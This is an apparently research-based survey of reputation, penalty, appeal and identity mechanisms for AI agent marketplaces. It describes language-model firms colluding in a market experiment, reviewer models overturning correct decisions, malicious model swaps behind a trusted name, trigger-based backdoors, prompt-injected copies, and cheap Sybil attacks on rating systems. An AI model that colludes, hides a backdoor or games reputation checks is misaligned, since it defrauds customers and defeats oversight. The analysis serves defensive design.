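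Ye and Steinhardt's only formal penalty is permanent removal, so an agent punished by mistake is removed for good. Research on multi-agent systems offers milder penalties. In a simulated yogurt factory, Yan and colleagues apply increasingly strong sanctions to a program that keeps filling bottles to the wrong level. The controller first adjusts the program's estimate of the flow. After three violations in a row, it starts a cleaning cycle, and after five, it stops using the filling station or calls a person to repair it. An enforcement system could similarly warn a false reporter before limiting its reports, though Yan and colleagues did not test language models.

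*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested graded penalties on language models. Pairs of agents ran firms that each decided how much of two products to make. Left alone, the firms often colluded by taking one product each. The enforcement system responded with a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, then suspension. Firms that resumed competing could earn credits that reduced their fines. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without enforcement and in 5.6% with it. A written ban without penalties only reduced this to 44.4%.

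Enforcement was mostly mild, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. But the firms also received a notice every round explaining their status and how to recover it, and the main comparison does not separate the effect of the notices from that of the fines. The system also penalised nearly the same market patterns the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms may have learned to avoid those patterns while coordinating in other ways.

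No one filed reports in this experiment, because a program detected collusion from public production figures. The experiment therefore shows that graded penalties can change how language-model agents behave, but not how well those penalties work against false accusers. The paper's condition for deterrence still applies to false accusers. The chance of a penalty times its size must at least equal the gain from the offence. If a system catches 80% of false reports and each is worth $100 to the liar, the penalty must be at least $125.

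Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also wrote their norms in a fixed grammar. Each rule specifies who it applies to, whether an action is required, allowed or forbidden, what the action is, when the rule applies, and what happens if someone breaks it. This leaves an accuser less room for interpretation. It works well when a program can check the condition, such as a catch above 15 fish, but a phrase like "deceptive advertisement" is still vague.

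Letting agents choose the penalties looks unwise. Several studies have used games in which players contribute to a shared pot and can pay to punish one another. Punishment raises contributions in human groups, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that it lowered contributions in four of nine models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no benefit at any model size. Some models punished the most generous players, starting in the first round, before they had anything to retaliate for.

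*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) points out that an agent may prefer to leave punishment to others, because the punisher uses its own resources while everyone shares the benefit. Reporting has the same problem, and a penalty for failed reports gives agents even more reason to leave it to others.

### Appeals

An appeal can correct a wrongful ban, but it also gives liars and offenders another chance to get the verdict they want. To limit this, Johnson's proposal would send each dispute to a new panel that excludes the original reviewers, and would require more votes to overturn a decision than were needed to make it. Anyone whose dispute fails loses reputation, and loses more if they had marked it as urgent. Each agent can file only a few disputes per period, and an item that attracts too many disputes goes to a human. Johnson simulated the voting system with 100 agents but did not test the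 dispute limits or sanctions.

A second judge can also replace a correct decision with a wrong one. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) had one language model review another's choice among seven policies. The correct choice was the best policy overall among those that met a protected requirement. Ali planted correct choices and gave the reviewer full power to replace them. The two models tested, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, each replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones.

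Ali then allowed a replacement only if the reviewer filed a record showing that the original choice broke the requirement and the new one met it. A program checked the record against the facts. This restriction protected every correct choice and still corrected as many violations as before. However, the reviewer could no longer improve a choice that was permissible but not the best. In a second set of tasks, on public spending, the restriction reduced the share of such choices that ended up optimal by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral.

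Telling the reviewer that it could keep a choice, replace it or pass it on did not reliably help. Qwen kept all 48 correct choices but also 19 of 48 violations, while Mistral replaced all 48 correct choices. Neither passed any case on. Both models are small, and stronger ones might do better. For appeals against bans, the results favour requiring specific evidence that the first verdict was wrong, at least when a program can check whether the rule was broken.

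Some proposals require anyone who challenges a ruling to risk money. In *Evidence Markets* (2026), traders bid for the right to challenge a language model's ruling, and the winner must stake money and submit a written argument. This discourages frivolous appeals, but an honest agent with little money could not afford a justified one. The paper also acknowledges that the model remains a single point of failure.

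Language models may still be useful for deciding disputes. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) studied disputes on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. When a result is contested, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. The models' rulings closely matched the final votes, although voters can be wrong too. Most disputes came from conflicting or delayed evidence about the event, so the models could not predict disputes from a bet's wording, and better-written rules would not prevent most of them.

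### Deposits and payments for truthful reports

Requiring a deposit that reporters forfeit if the judge rejects their report makes false reports expensive, even for an agent that does not care about its reputation. Suppose a liar gains $100 from a rival's removal and fools the judge 5% of the time. A deposit of more than $5.26 makes the lie unprofitable on average. But if the judge wrongly rejects 10% of accurate reports, an honest reporter loses an average of about 53 cents per report and may gain nothing from a successful one. To offset that loss, the platform would have to pay for valid reports, which gives people a reason to manufacture violations.

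*TRUST* (2025), a design for auditing the reasoning of language models, makes auditors who vote wrongly less likely to forfeit money if their past votes were correct. Suppose a correct vote earns $1, a forfeiture costs $20, and the chance of forfeiture after a wrong vote ranges from 10% for the best record to 90% for the worst. An honest auditor who errs 10% of the time earns an average of 70 cents per vote with the best record and loses an average of 90 cents with the worst. As with EscRepVote, a run of honest mistakes can drive an auditor out.

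There is little evidence on how language-model agents respond when they can lose a deposit for a false report. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang et al., 2025) proposes that dishonest reporters lose their deposit, their reputation and their place in future teams. The experiments measured how accurately the system detected attacks and how quickly it recorded batches of agents' activity on a blockchain, but not whether the penalties made agents more honest.

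Peer prediction does not need a judge. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed paying each reviewer according to how well their report predicts that of another, randomly chosen reviewer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that if all reviewers start with the same beliefs, each does best by reporting honestly when the others do, even if nobody learns the truth.

For example, suppose half of all posts break a rule and each reviewer judges correctly 80% of the time. If one reviewer sees a breach, the chance that another reviewer sees one too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If the first reviewer sees no breach, the chance that the other sees one is 32%. The system turns each report into the matching forecast of the other reviewer's report and pays 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. If the other reviewer is honest, a truthful report earns 0.78 on average and a false one earns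 0.65.

Reviewers can earn even more if they all report a breach every time. Each then receives 0.90, and anyone who switches to honest reporting loses money. Bad agents that agreed to accuse everybody would therefore earn more than honest reviewers. The payments must also outweigh what a liar can gain elsewhere. If a false report brings in $100 of a rival's business, the system would have to multiply these payments by about 770 to make honesty more profitable.

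Two recent papers apply peer prediction to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train them, and proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can replace the assumption of shared beliefs. A platform where most agents run on a few similar models may not have such a pool. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a different reward formula and offers a proof that truthful reporting is the best strategy. But under that formula, an agent that always swapped "breach" and "no breach" would earn as much as an honest one. Neither paper's proofs cover agents that profit when a competitor is banned.

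## What does a reputation mean when an agent can be copied, sold or changed?

A reputation is useful only if the party that earned it is the one that will act next. People take this for granted about one another, but the operator of an AI agent can replace any of the agent's parts, including its model, prompt, tools, stored memory and account keys, without changing the agent's name.

*AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of an agent's identity. The model is a trained file, which stays the same until someone retrains it. A workload is one running copy of the agent on a particular machine. A delegated identity is a grant of authority, such as a login token, that traces back to a person or organisation. Ratings usually refer instead to a username, a package name or a registry number.

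### One name, different agents

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an operator who registers a valid identity, builds a high reputation and then secretly switches to a malicious model. An honest operator can cause a milder problem by installing a cheaper model or rewriting the prompt. Suppose an agent has 98 good outcomes and no bad ones, which gives it a Beta score of 0.99, and its operator then installs a model that fails half the time. The score falls to 0.75 only after the new model has done 96 jobs and failed 48 of them.

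One defence against someone swapping an agent's model is to publish a hash of the model, a short code that changes if the file does, and have a trusted issuer vouch for it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* objects that an attacker who compromises the issuer can get it to vouch for the new model too. The paper proposes checking whether the agent still behaves like the model it declares. This check works without the issuer, but a malicious model that behaves normally until a rare trigger appears would probably pass.

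One configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous copies, which share a name and a record but may not behave alike. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that copies can differ because of their users' instructions, a malfunction or an attacker's interference. If a prompt injection corrupts one copy in a thousand, the shared score barely changes. An operator with an excellent record can also start a thousand copies and cheat a thousand customers before the first complaint appears.

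Add-ons can also change after approval. For example, the test skill from the security firm AIR kept its clean scan results after AIR replaced the web page it relied on. A hash of the skill's files would not have revealed the change, because the files were the same.

### Buying a record

ERC-8004 openly allows an agent's owner to transfer its reputation record to someone else. Each agent is a token, and De Rossi and colleagues specify that whoever owns the token owns the agent and can transfer it. Feedback is linked to the agent's number, so it stays with the agent when the token is transferred.

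A seller might register an agent, collect good ratings, honest or false, and sell the token. The buyer can then replace the registration file with one that points to a different service. Xiong and colleagues explain that the registry clears the agent's payment address when the token is transferred, and that the buyer must prove control of a new one with a digital signature. This keeps customers' money from going to the seller, but the registry does not clear the ratings, so a program that reads only the score cannot detect the change.

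The transfer is public, so a careful relying party could ignore ratings from before it. But many transfers are not sales. Brickken, a company that registers agents for its customers, owns the tokens until a customer asks to take custody. A rule that discarded earlier ratings at every transfer would penalise customers for taking control of their agents.

Some sales could include the agent as well as its name. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a related standard, ERC-7857, that lets a token carry encrypted data such as the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). After such a sale, the old ratings would still describe the agent, at least until the buyer changed it.

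There is also an economic case for letting people sell their reputations. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites a model by Tadelis in which sellers behave well until they leave because they can then sell their names privately. That would ease the exit problem. On a blockchain, though, customers can see the sale, and if they trust the name less as a result, it is worth less and sellers have less incentive to behave well.

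A thief can take over an agent's record by stealing a key. Quicknode distinguishes the address that owns the token from the wallet the agent uses to sign and act. Someone who steals the wallet's key can pose as the agent until the owner authorises a different wallet. Someone who steals the owner's key can do everything a buyer of the token can, and the standard describes no way for the victim to recover the token.

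### Using a name without its key

An impostor on an ordinary website often needs no key, because visiting programs give their names in text that anyone can copy. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports findings from Cequence, which sells protection against bots. During one week in October 2026, attackers trying stolen usernames and passwords visited an online marketplace 414,210 times under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

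Cequence also found a real agent posing as a person's browser. In September, the day after a major platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic began signing in, reviewing bills and adding devices to shopping carts on a telecom company's sites. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to at least 19,000. The traffic stood out when the browser was updated. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but nearly all of this traffic switched within 48 hours.

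These cases come from one vendor's customers, so they do not show how common impersonation is overall. All 414,210 visits ended in an error, so it is unclear whether using the real agent's name helped the attackers. The impersonation could still have hurt the real agent, because a marketplace that responded by blocking the name would also have blocked that agent's users.

Digital signatures make names harder to copy. Chan and colleagues list three attacks that an ID system must prevent: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Existing encryption and signatures can deal with the first two. Preventing the third requires a verifiable link between the ID and each of the agent's outputs. Even then, a signature proves only who holds a key and cannot confirm which model is running.

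### Why free names make newcomers suspect

Friedman and Resnick use a simple game to show how free names harm honest people. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history of every name.

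If names are permanent, players can sustain nearly full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If players can change names freely, a cheater can take a new name and look exactly like a newcomer. Newcomers must therefore get worse treatment than veterans, or players will gain by cheating and then changing names. In an arrangement that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with veterans, who sometimes cheat them.

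Suppose α is 0.1, so players stay for ten rounds on average. In a large population with very few mistakes, a veteran has to cheat a newcomer about 58% of the time to make changing names unprofitable. Each time, the newcomer ends up 2 worse off than under cooperation and the veteran only 1 better off, so the group loses 1. The average payoff per round is:

1 − α/(2 − α)

This is about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation. If players stay for only four rounds on average, it falls to about 0.86. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better when the population is large and some players make mistakes or act maliciously.

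Distrust of newcomers is likely to do more harm among AI agents, because operators can replace them often and create them in bulk. Xiong and colleagues found that 446 transactions, 2.6% of all registration transactions on Ethereum, created 48.3% of the agents there. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base, but only 12.1% on BSC. If 1,000 honest newcomers join a market at the same time as 9,000 new agents from one dishonest operator, a relying party that cannot tell them apart should give each newcomer a 10% chance of being honest. It might reasonably refuse to deal with any of them.

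Dues must also be a real loss to deter cheats. In the game, newcomers pay them to strangers, but an operator with thousands of agents can have them deal with one another and build up records for just the transaction fees. An honest newcomer still has to accept bad terms from strangers.

### When a good record makes cheating more tempting

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either keep earning fees or steal what customers have entrusted to it and start again. A better reputation brings in more business, which increases both the future fees and the amount available to steal. If reputations change slowly and the agent has no deposit at risk, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when:

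θ > f/(1 − β)

Here θ is the share of the entrusted money that the agent can steal, f is its fee per dollar, and β is the value it places on a dollar in the next period compared with a dollar now. Suppose the agent can steal 70 cents of each dollar and charges a 6-cent fee. If β is 0.9, the fees from keeping that dollar of business forever are worth 60 cents today, less than the agent could steal, so each extra dollar of business makes cheating more attractive. If β is 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20, so a better reputation encourages honesty.

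An operator who plans to replace an agent soon has little interest in its future fees, which corresponds to a low β. Gatta and colleagues have not tested the model on market data.

They also compare making a cheating agent start again under a new name with letting it keep its old name and a damaged score. Cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the agent had to start again, because the old name retained part of its long history. A system that forces known cheats to start again may therefore deter them better than one that only lowers their scores, provided new names begin with very little trust.

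### What should the record belong to?

One answer is to attach the record to the operator. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares this to license plates, which link cars to drivers. An operator's record survives model updates and covers every copy, and a victim knows whom to sue. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name privately and reveal it only when necessary. But a firm's record may be a poor guide to any one of its thousands of agents.

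*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal from a developer on an Ethereum research forum, gives an agent a single, non-transferable identity across several blockchains. The owner links this identity to the agent's ERC-8004 registrations. Good ratings count only while the link is active, but penalties remain after the owner removes the link, so an agent cannot escape a penalty by unlinking a registration and linking it again. However, the identity depends on a wallet, and an operator can open a new one. An owner can also sell the wallet's private key. Unlike a token transfer, this sale leaves no public trace, but the buyer has to trust the seller not to keep a copy of the key.

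TAP's scoring formula creates a further problem by giving a bonus for each blockchain on which an agent has ratings. An agent with four perfect ratings, one on each of four chains, gets a score of 6,200 out of 10,000, while an agent with 1,024 ratings averaging 80 out of 100 on a single chain gets 6,100.

Another option is to attach the record to a specific version of the agent, so that ratings describe the model that did the work. In the public discussion of *ERC-8259*, a draft standard for agent identity and reputation, one participant suggested that every new model should start with no reputation. The draft's author suggested instead either letting an upgraded model inherit part of its predecessor's reputation or requiring a new identity only after a major change. Chan and colleagues would give a retrained model a new identifier that links to the old one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus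 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to signal material changes, which would trigger a new check of the agent's credentials.

If reputation resets with every update, an agent that gets a new model every month never has more than a month's record and faces a newcomer's disadvantages each time. Just before an update, it has little reason to protect a reputation it is about to lose, and its operator may postpone a security fix to keep a good score. Carrying over part of the record is a reasonable compromise. In the earlier example, if the 98 good outcomes counted for a quarter of their weight after the model changed, the score would fall to 0.75 after about 23 jobs instead of 96.

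Records can also be kept separately for each type of task, as *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes. Each record, or card, gives more weight to recent results and stricter checks. In the paper's hypothetical example, two agents compete to audit a financial program that handles $10 million. One has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, but only ten security jobs, which automated scanners checked. The other has completed 50 debugging jobs, but human experts reviewed its 30 security audits and approved 85% of them. A single score would probably favour the first agent, while the security cards favour the second.

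Separate cards stop an agent from using a reputation for easy work to win a difficult job, but each card then rests on less evidence. With only 30 audits, the second agent's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. Every agent also enters each new field without a record. Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits or practice tasks for such agents, but they have not tested the framework. A change of model would not show on the cards either, since the new model would inherit all of them.

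The remaining option is to tie each record to a verified person or company. Friedman and Resnick suggest that an intermediary give each person a single "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier for each community, without learning which one. They compare the method to an applicant sealing a chosen name in an envelope with carbon paper and signing the outside. The intermediary checks that the applicant has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the paper inside. A banned person could not get a second identifier, and nobody would need to reveal their real name. The scheme identifies people rather than agents, so an operator's thousand agents would share one record. People could also still lend or sell their identifiers.

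None of these answers is enough alone, because a reputation record has to cover both honesty and skill. Penalties for dishonesty should follow the operator, who chooses the model and is still there after an update. Evidence of skill should be tied to the model version and the task, because a new model may be better or worse at a given job.

### The price of verified identity

Verification can expose people even when their names stay private. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to the cookies that track people across websites, because outsiders could record where an ID appears and infer its user's preferences. Advertisers could then target the agent to influence what it buys. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that less anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers.

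ID requirements can also exclude honest users. People who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue IDs for them, so a service that requires IDs could lock them out or force them to use a large provider. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated issuer, similar to the one that made security certificates easy for websites to obtain. Fees are a poor substitute for IDs because, as Friedman and Resnick show, a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats can drive out poorer honest users.

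Whoever issues identities gains power over the market, since losing an ID could mean losing access to every service that requires one. Governments could also force an issuer to reveal its users. An issuer may also fail to do its job. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes how TRUSTe, later TrustARC, often certified websites' privacy policies without carrying out any checks. A 2009 study by Edelman found that TRUSTe-certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than sites without its certificate.

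Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly on services where agents make financial transactions or contact people. They would still let agents without IDs use these services, perhaps with limits on how many requests they can make.

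## Which defences make a reputation costly to fake?

If a service accepts agents without verified IDs, someone will register several and pass them off as belonging to different people. No scoring rule can prevent this, but a rule can make the extra accounts nearly worthless to that person.

### Why fake identities are always possible

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that when no central authority vouches for participants, two accounts can directly prove they belong to different parties only by doing something one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as 1,000 participants. Harder puzzles do not help, because they shut out the weakest honest participants first. If the puzzles arrive at different times, even a weak attacker can open unlimited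 accounts by solving them one after another on the same computer.

Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers also fails. If a newcomer needs five vouchers, five dishonest members can vouch for any number of fake accounts. A single weak attacker can exploit even honest vouchers if they run their checks at different times. With 100 honest members, the attacker can present a different name to each group of five and get 20 identities accepted.

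Douceur concludes that a system without an authority can limit fake identities only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone checks all newcomers at the same moment, and newcomers need more vouchers than there are dishonest members. No large open network meets these conditions. Resources are especially unequal in agent networks, since agents can run on a laptop or in a data centre.

Some systems that seem to have no authority rely on a hidden one. For example, a store that limits downloads per internet address depends on the organisations that hand out addresses.

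### Scores that depend on who is asking

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005), Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation score can resist Sybil attacks. Traupman explains that a score is symmetric if relabelling the participants would not change it. Plain averages, Beta scores and download counts are all symmetric.

A symmetric reputation rule, which looks only at the pattern of endorsements, lets an attacker match anyone's score by copying the network. Suppose Ana and Ben have each endorsed Carla, who has the highest score. An attacker opens three accounts and has two of them endorse the third. The network now consists of two identical halves, so the rule must give the third account the same score as Carla. The same attack works on a network of any size.

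Now suppose Ana calculates her own scores by following endorsements outward from herself. She reaches Carla but not the attacker's half, so all three fake accounts score zero. To raise those scores, the attacker needs an endorsement from someone she can reach, which creating more accounts doesn't provide. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scores based on paths or flows from a starting point resist Sybil attacks.

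A starting point is not enough if the rule lets trust build up inside the attacker's group, as happened with EigenTrust's colluders. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) cites an attack on personalised PageRank, which ranks participants by a random walk from one of them. The attacker adds one fake account and creates very strong links to and from their original account.

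Personal scores also have drawbacks. Two buyers may see different scores for the same agent, and a buyer with no history sees none. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture that a reputation system cannot at the same time be generalisable, free of trusted parties and resistant to Sybil attacks. This is unproven, but Anduin, the most developed system of this kind for agents, does give up a universal score.

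### Anduin: a rating made from payments

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) calculate ratings from payments that agents have already made through x402. They did the work at Circle, the company that issues USDC, the digital dollar that agents use for most x402 payments.

When a buyer's agent needs a service it has never used, Anduin first finds the providers that the buyer has paid in the last 90 days. It then finds those providers' other customers, and then the new providers that those customers have paid.

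Anduin treats each link on a route as a pipe whose width is the total amount paid. The new provider's rating is the maximum flow, the most that could pass from the buyer to that provider through all the pipes at once. If the buyer has paid a translation service $10, and a fellow customer has paid $6 to the translation service and $4 to a new map service, the narrowest pipe is $4 wide, so the map service scores 4.

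An attacker who wants a fake map service to outrank the real one could pay it $1 million from a second account and keep the money, since both accounts are theirs. But the paying account must also be a customer of the translation service, and if it has paid only 2 cents there, the fake service scores 0.02. With 100 such accounts, the score is 2, because the attacker has paid the translation service $2 in total. To beat the real map service, the attacker must pay the translation service more than $4, however many accounts they use.

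Ramji and colleagues prove in general that if a provider has no genuine customers, its score cannot exceed what the attacker has paid to honest providers. Under the strict maximum flow, there is also a second limit: no score can exceed the buyer's own past spending, which is $10 in this example.

That second limit causes ties because several candidates can reach the same ceiling. Anduin ranks an average of 381 candidates per buyer, and under the strict rule, 78% of buyers had ties. Bazaar, a 2011 design by Post, Shah and Mislove, also calculated maximum flow over past transactions, but it used the result to judge whether one proposed purchase was safe, so it didn't have to rank candidates.

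Ramji and colleagues therefore offer two looser versions. Suppose the buyer has paid a known provider $4. One fellow customer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a new one, and another has paid $1 to each. The strict score is 4, because the buyer's $4 payment limits the total. The summed version applies the $4 limit to each fellow customer separately, for a score of 4 + 1 = 5. The pooled version multiplies the limit by the number of fellow customers who have paid the new provider and applies it to their combined total. Here the limit is $8 and the total is $9, so the score is 8.

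### How well Anduin worked

The data cover 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made on 16 blockchains over 157 days in 2026. The median payment was one cent. Ramji and colleagues calculated ratings from the 90 days before 21 June and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. They then added a fake provider to the data and worked out the cheapest way to move it up every buyer's list.

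| Rule | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-10 place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All customers, counted (plain usage) | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 | $310 |
| Fellow customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Fellow customers, counted (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | $100 | $50 |
| Anduin, strict | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 | $898 |
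| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 | $494 |
| Anduin, pooled | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 | $554 |

Anduin predicted buyers' choices no better than collaborative filtering, the "customers who bought this also bought" method, but it is harder to manipulate. To take first place with all 813 buyers in the test, an attacker had to spend 20% of the buyers' combined spending under Anduin's pooled version, compared with 0.9% under collaborative filtering. Of the three Anduin versions, the pooled one makes first place the most expensive, because it gives popular honest providers higher scores while each dollar the attacker spends still buys at most one point. A top-10 or top-25 place costs more under the strict version than under the pooled one. The plain usage rule makes first place far more expensive than Anduin does, at about 12.8 million fake payments, but it predicts buyers' choices poorly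 and its lower places are cheap.

The paper's headline accuracy for Anduin, 23.6%, comes from a different weighting, which takes the logarithm of each payment total so that large sums count for less. Ramji and colleagues don't report how much it would cost to attack that weighting, but it is probably easier to attack. An honest customer who has paid $100 gets a weight of about 4.6, while 49 fake customers who have paid 10 cents each get a slightly higher combined weight, at a total cost of under $7 including fees.

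Weighting by the number of different days on which a customer paid was more accurate still, ranking the next provider first for 25.5% of buyers. An attacker cannot raise that number by paying for more transactions on the same day, but one with enough patience or enough accounts could still build up a record.

The test covers a small and unusual group. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following month, and only 813 of those tried a new provider that at least two buyers had already paid. These 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total, and the largest buyer spent $12,612 of that. Taking first place with that buyer cost $291, or 2.3% of its spending.

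### Where Anduin's limits fail

The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays. An attacker can break this assumption by first selling the buyer a cheap, genuine service. Once the buyer has paid $1 for it, fake customers can pay for it too, and the attacker keeps the money. Under the strict version, this adds at most 1 point, because the buyer paid only $1. The summed version counts that $1 separately for each fake customer, so 100 of them add 100 points for about $3.40 in fees.

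The proof also covers only providers with no genuine customers. Under the pooled version, a provider with one real customer could raise its score cheaply. Suppose the buyer has paid a known provider $4, and one real customer has paid $100 to that provider and $100 to a new one. The new provider scores 4. If 24 fake customers each pay both providers a fraction of a cent, the buyer's pipe becomes 25 times as wide and the new provider's score rises to 100. The fees come to less than $1. Ramji and colleagues did not test this case, and the summed version does not have this problem.

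The same spending can promote many fake providers. Stannat and colleagues point out that under maximum flow no fake account can outscore the attacker's original one, but the fakes' combined score can grow without limit. In Anduin, an attacker who has paid the translation service $5 can raise a hundred fake services to a score of 5 each, paying only fees for the extra ones. If buyers expose one fake service, the attacker can switch to another.

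An attack may cost less than the table shows, because Ramji and colleagues count every payment to an honest provider as a loss. The attacker receives translations for that money, and may be able to use or resell them.

Payments also measure how much business a provider gets rather than how good its service is, because a cheated customer pays as much as a satisfied one. Repeat payments would distinguish the two, but 51.1% of the buyer–provider pairs in the data had only one payment.

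Anduin's other gap is its handling of newcomers. A buyer who has made no payments gets no ratings, and a new provider gets none until a fellow customer pays it. An honest provider with no customers could get a score only by doing what the attacker does. Even among established providers, Anduin could not reach the one the buyer chose in 9.3% of cases.

### Repairing the ratings themselves

Unlike payments, ratings can record whether the customer was satisfied. Ramji and colleagues dismiss ERC-8004's ratings as sparse, at fewer than 4,000, but Xiong and colleagues counted 155,300. The difficulty is knowing which ratings to believe. Xiong and colleagues recommend five changes to how the registry handles ratings but have not built or tested any of them.

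The simplest defence is to give values a type. A public list would set the unit, the permitted range and the direction (whether higher is better) for each tag, and the software would reject anything outside the range. This would stop one enormous number from dominating an average, and would keep revenue in dollars separate from delays in milliseconds. Whoever maintained the list would have some power over a system designed to have no one in charge. False values within the range, such as a false 100 on a scale of 0 to 100, would still count.

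A more robust formula would limit the effect of such ratings. Besides the median, Xiong and colleagues suggest a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest. If an agent has 20 honest ratings of 60 and an attacker adds four of 100, a mean that trims 20% from each end drops all four and stays at 60. With eight false ratings, some remain after trimming and the score rises to about 67, compared with 71 for a plain mean. But trimming also hides rare, serious harm. If an agent cheats one customer in 20, the honest complaints are the lowest ratings, so trimming removes them.

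Xiong and colleagues also propose limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. Counting that reviewer only once would remove the effect of the repeated ratings, but the reviewer could restore it by opening 1,180 more wallets and rating the agent from each.

Requiring proof of an interaction makes those wallets less useful. The registry could require every rating to refer to a real payment or a confirmed task, or at least report ratings with and without evidence separately. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* suggests linking a payment claim to the transaction on the blockchain, and a claim about the service to a signed delivery receipt.

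Proof of payment works better against bad-mouthing than against ballot stuffing. A rival who wants to file ten zero ratings of an agent that charges $1 per job must pay the agent's owner $10. An owner who praises their own agent from another wallet gets the payment back and loses only the fees. At the typical x402 price of one cent per job, the rival's ten ratings would cost only ten cents plus fees.

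The requirement would also silence honest reviewers who had no reason to pay, and it would expose customers' purchases. If providers have to sign receipts, they could refuse to sign for customers who seem unhappy.

Xiong and colleagues also propose making influence cost more as the stakes rise. Reviewers could put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating, or a rating could count for more when the reviewer has paid the agent more.

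As with deposits on accusations, the deterrent depends on how often disputes succeed. If an attacker files 60 false ratings with a $1 deposit on each, and challengers overturn 10% of them, the attacker can expect to lose $6. Deterring a manipulation worth $50 would take deposits of more than $8 per rating, and few honest customers would deposit $8 to review a one-cent service.

Weighting by payment volume makes a reputation hard to fake only when the money has to go to someone outside the attacker's control. Otherwise, an attacker can send the same $100 around a circle of accounts 50 times and show $5,000 of business. In Ramji and colleagues' test, the rule based on fellow customers' spending had this flaw, and an attacker could take first place for two cents.

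Attackers can also split a deposit across several accounts. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider) studies networks in which people who have put down deposits to help run a blockchain take on additional jobs. An attacker may keep some accounts out of an attack to protect those accounts' deposits, or attack with several accounts at once. The paper proves that no rule for confiscating deposits can prevent both. Ratings are a different setting, but anyone designing deposits for reviewers should expect attackers to split them.

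The last proposal is to group reviewers whose wallets share a first funder or a verified identity, and to cap each group's influence. The ban on rating one's own agent would then cover every wallet in the owner's group. This is the most direct answer to cheap wallets. Under a strict cap, the 20 wallets that wrote about 74% of BSC's ratings would count as one reviewer. But like the Sybil count, grouping by funder would merge strangers who share a funder and miss an attacker who funds each wallet separately.

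These repairs depend on one another. A cap per reviewer achieves little without grouping, and proof of payment achieves little if the reviewer and the agent have the same owner. If the registry adopted only one, grouping would probably be the most effective against the patterns that Xiong and colleagues found.

### Checking the work itself

A customer may not need to trust a rating if someone can check the work. In ERC-8004, De Rossi and colleagues list three ways to check work, and they intend the level of checking to rise with the value at risk.

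In re-execution, a validator who has put down a deposit repeats the job and compares the results. This can catch an agent that returns made-up answers, but a full check costs at least as much as the job. Spot checks are cheaper, and they can deter faking if the agent also has a deposit to lose. If an agent saves 50 cents by faking a job and validators check 5% of jobs, a deposit of more than $9.50 makes faking unprofitable on average. The method suits tasks with a repeatable answer. Two honest runs of a language model can produce different reports, and the validator then has to judge whether both are acceptable. The validators may also be fake accounts run by one party.

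Secure hardware is a protected area of a chip that signs a statement identifying the program it ran. This statement can expose an operator who advertises one model and runs a cheaper one. The customer has to trust the chip's maker, and attackers may extract secrets from the chip or tamper with it before delivery.

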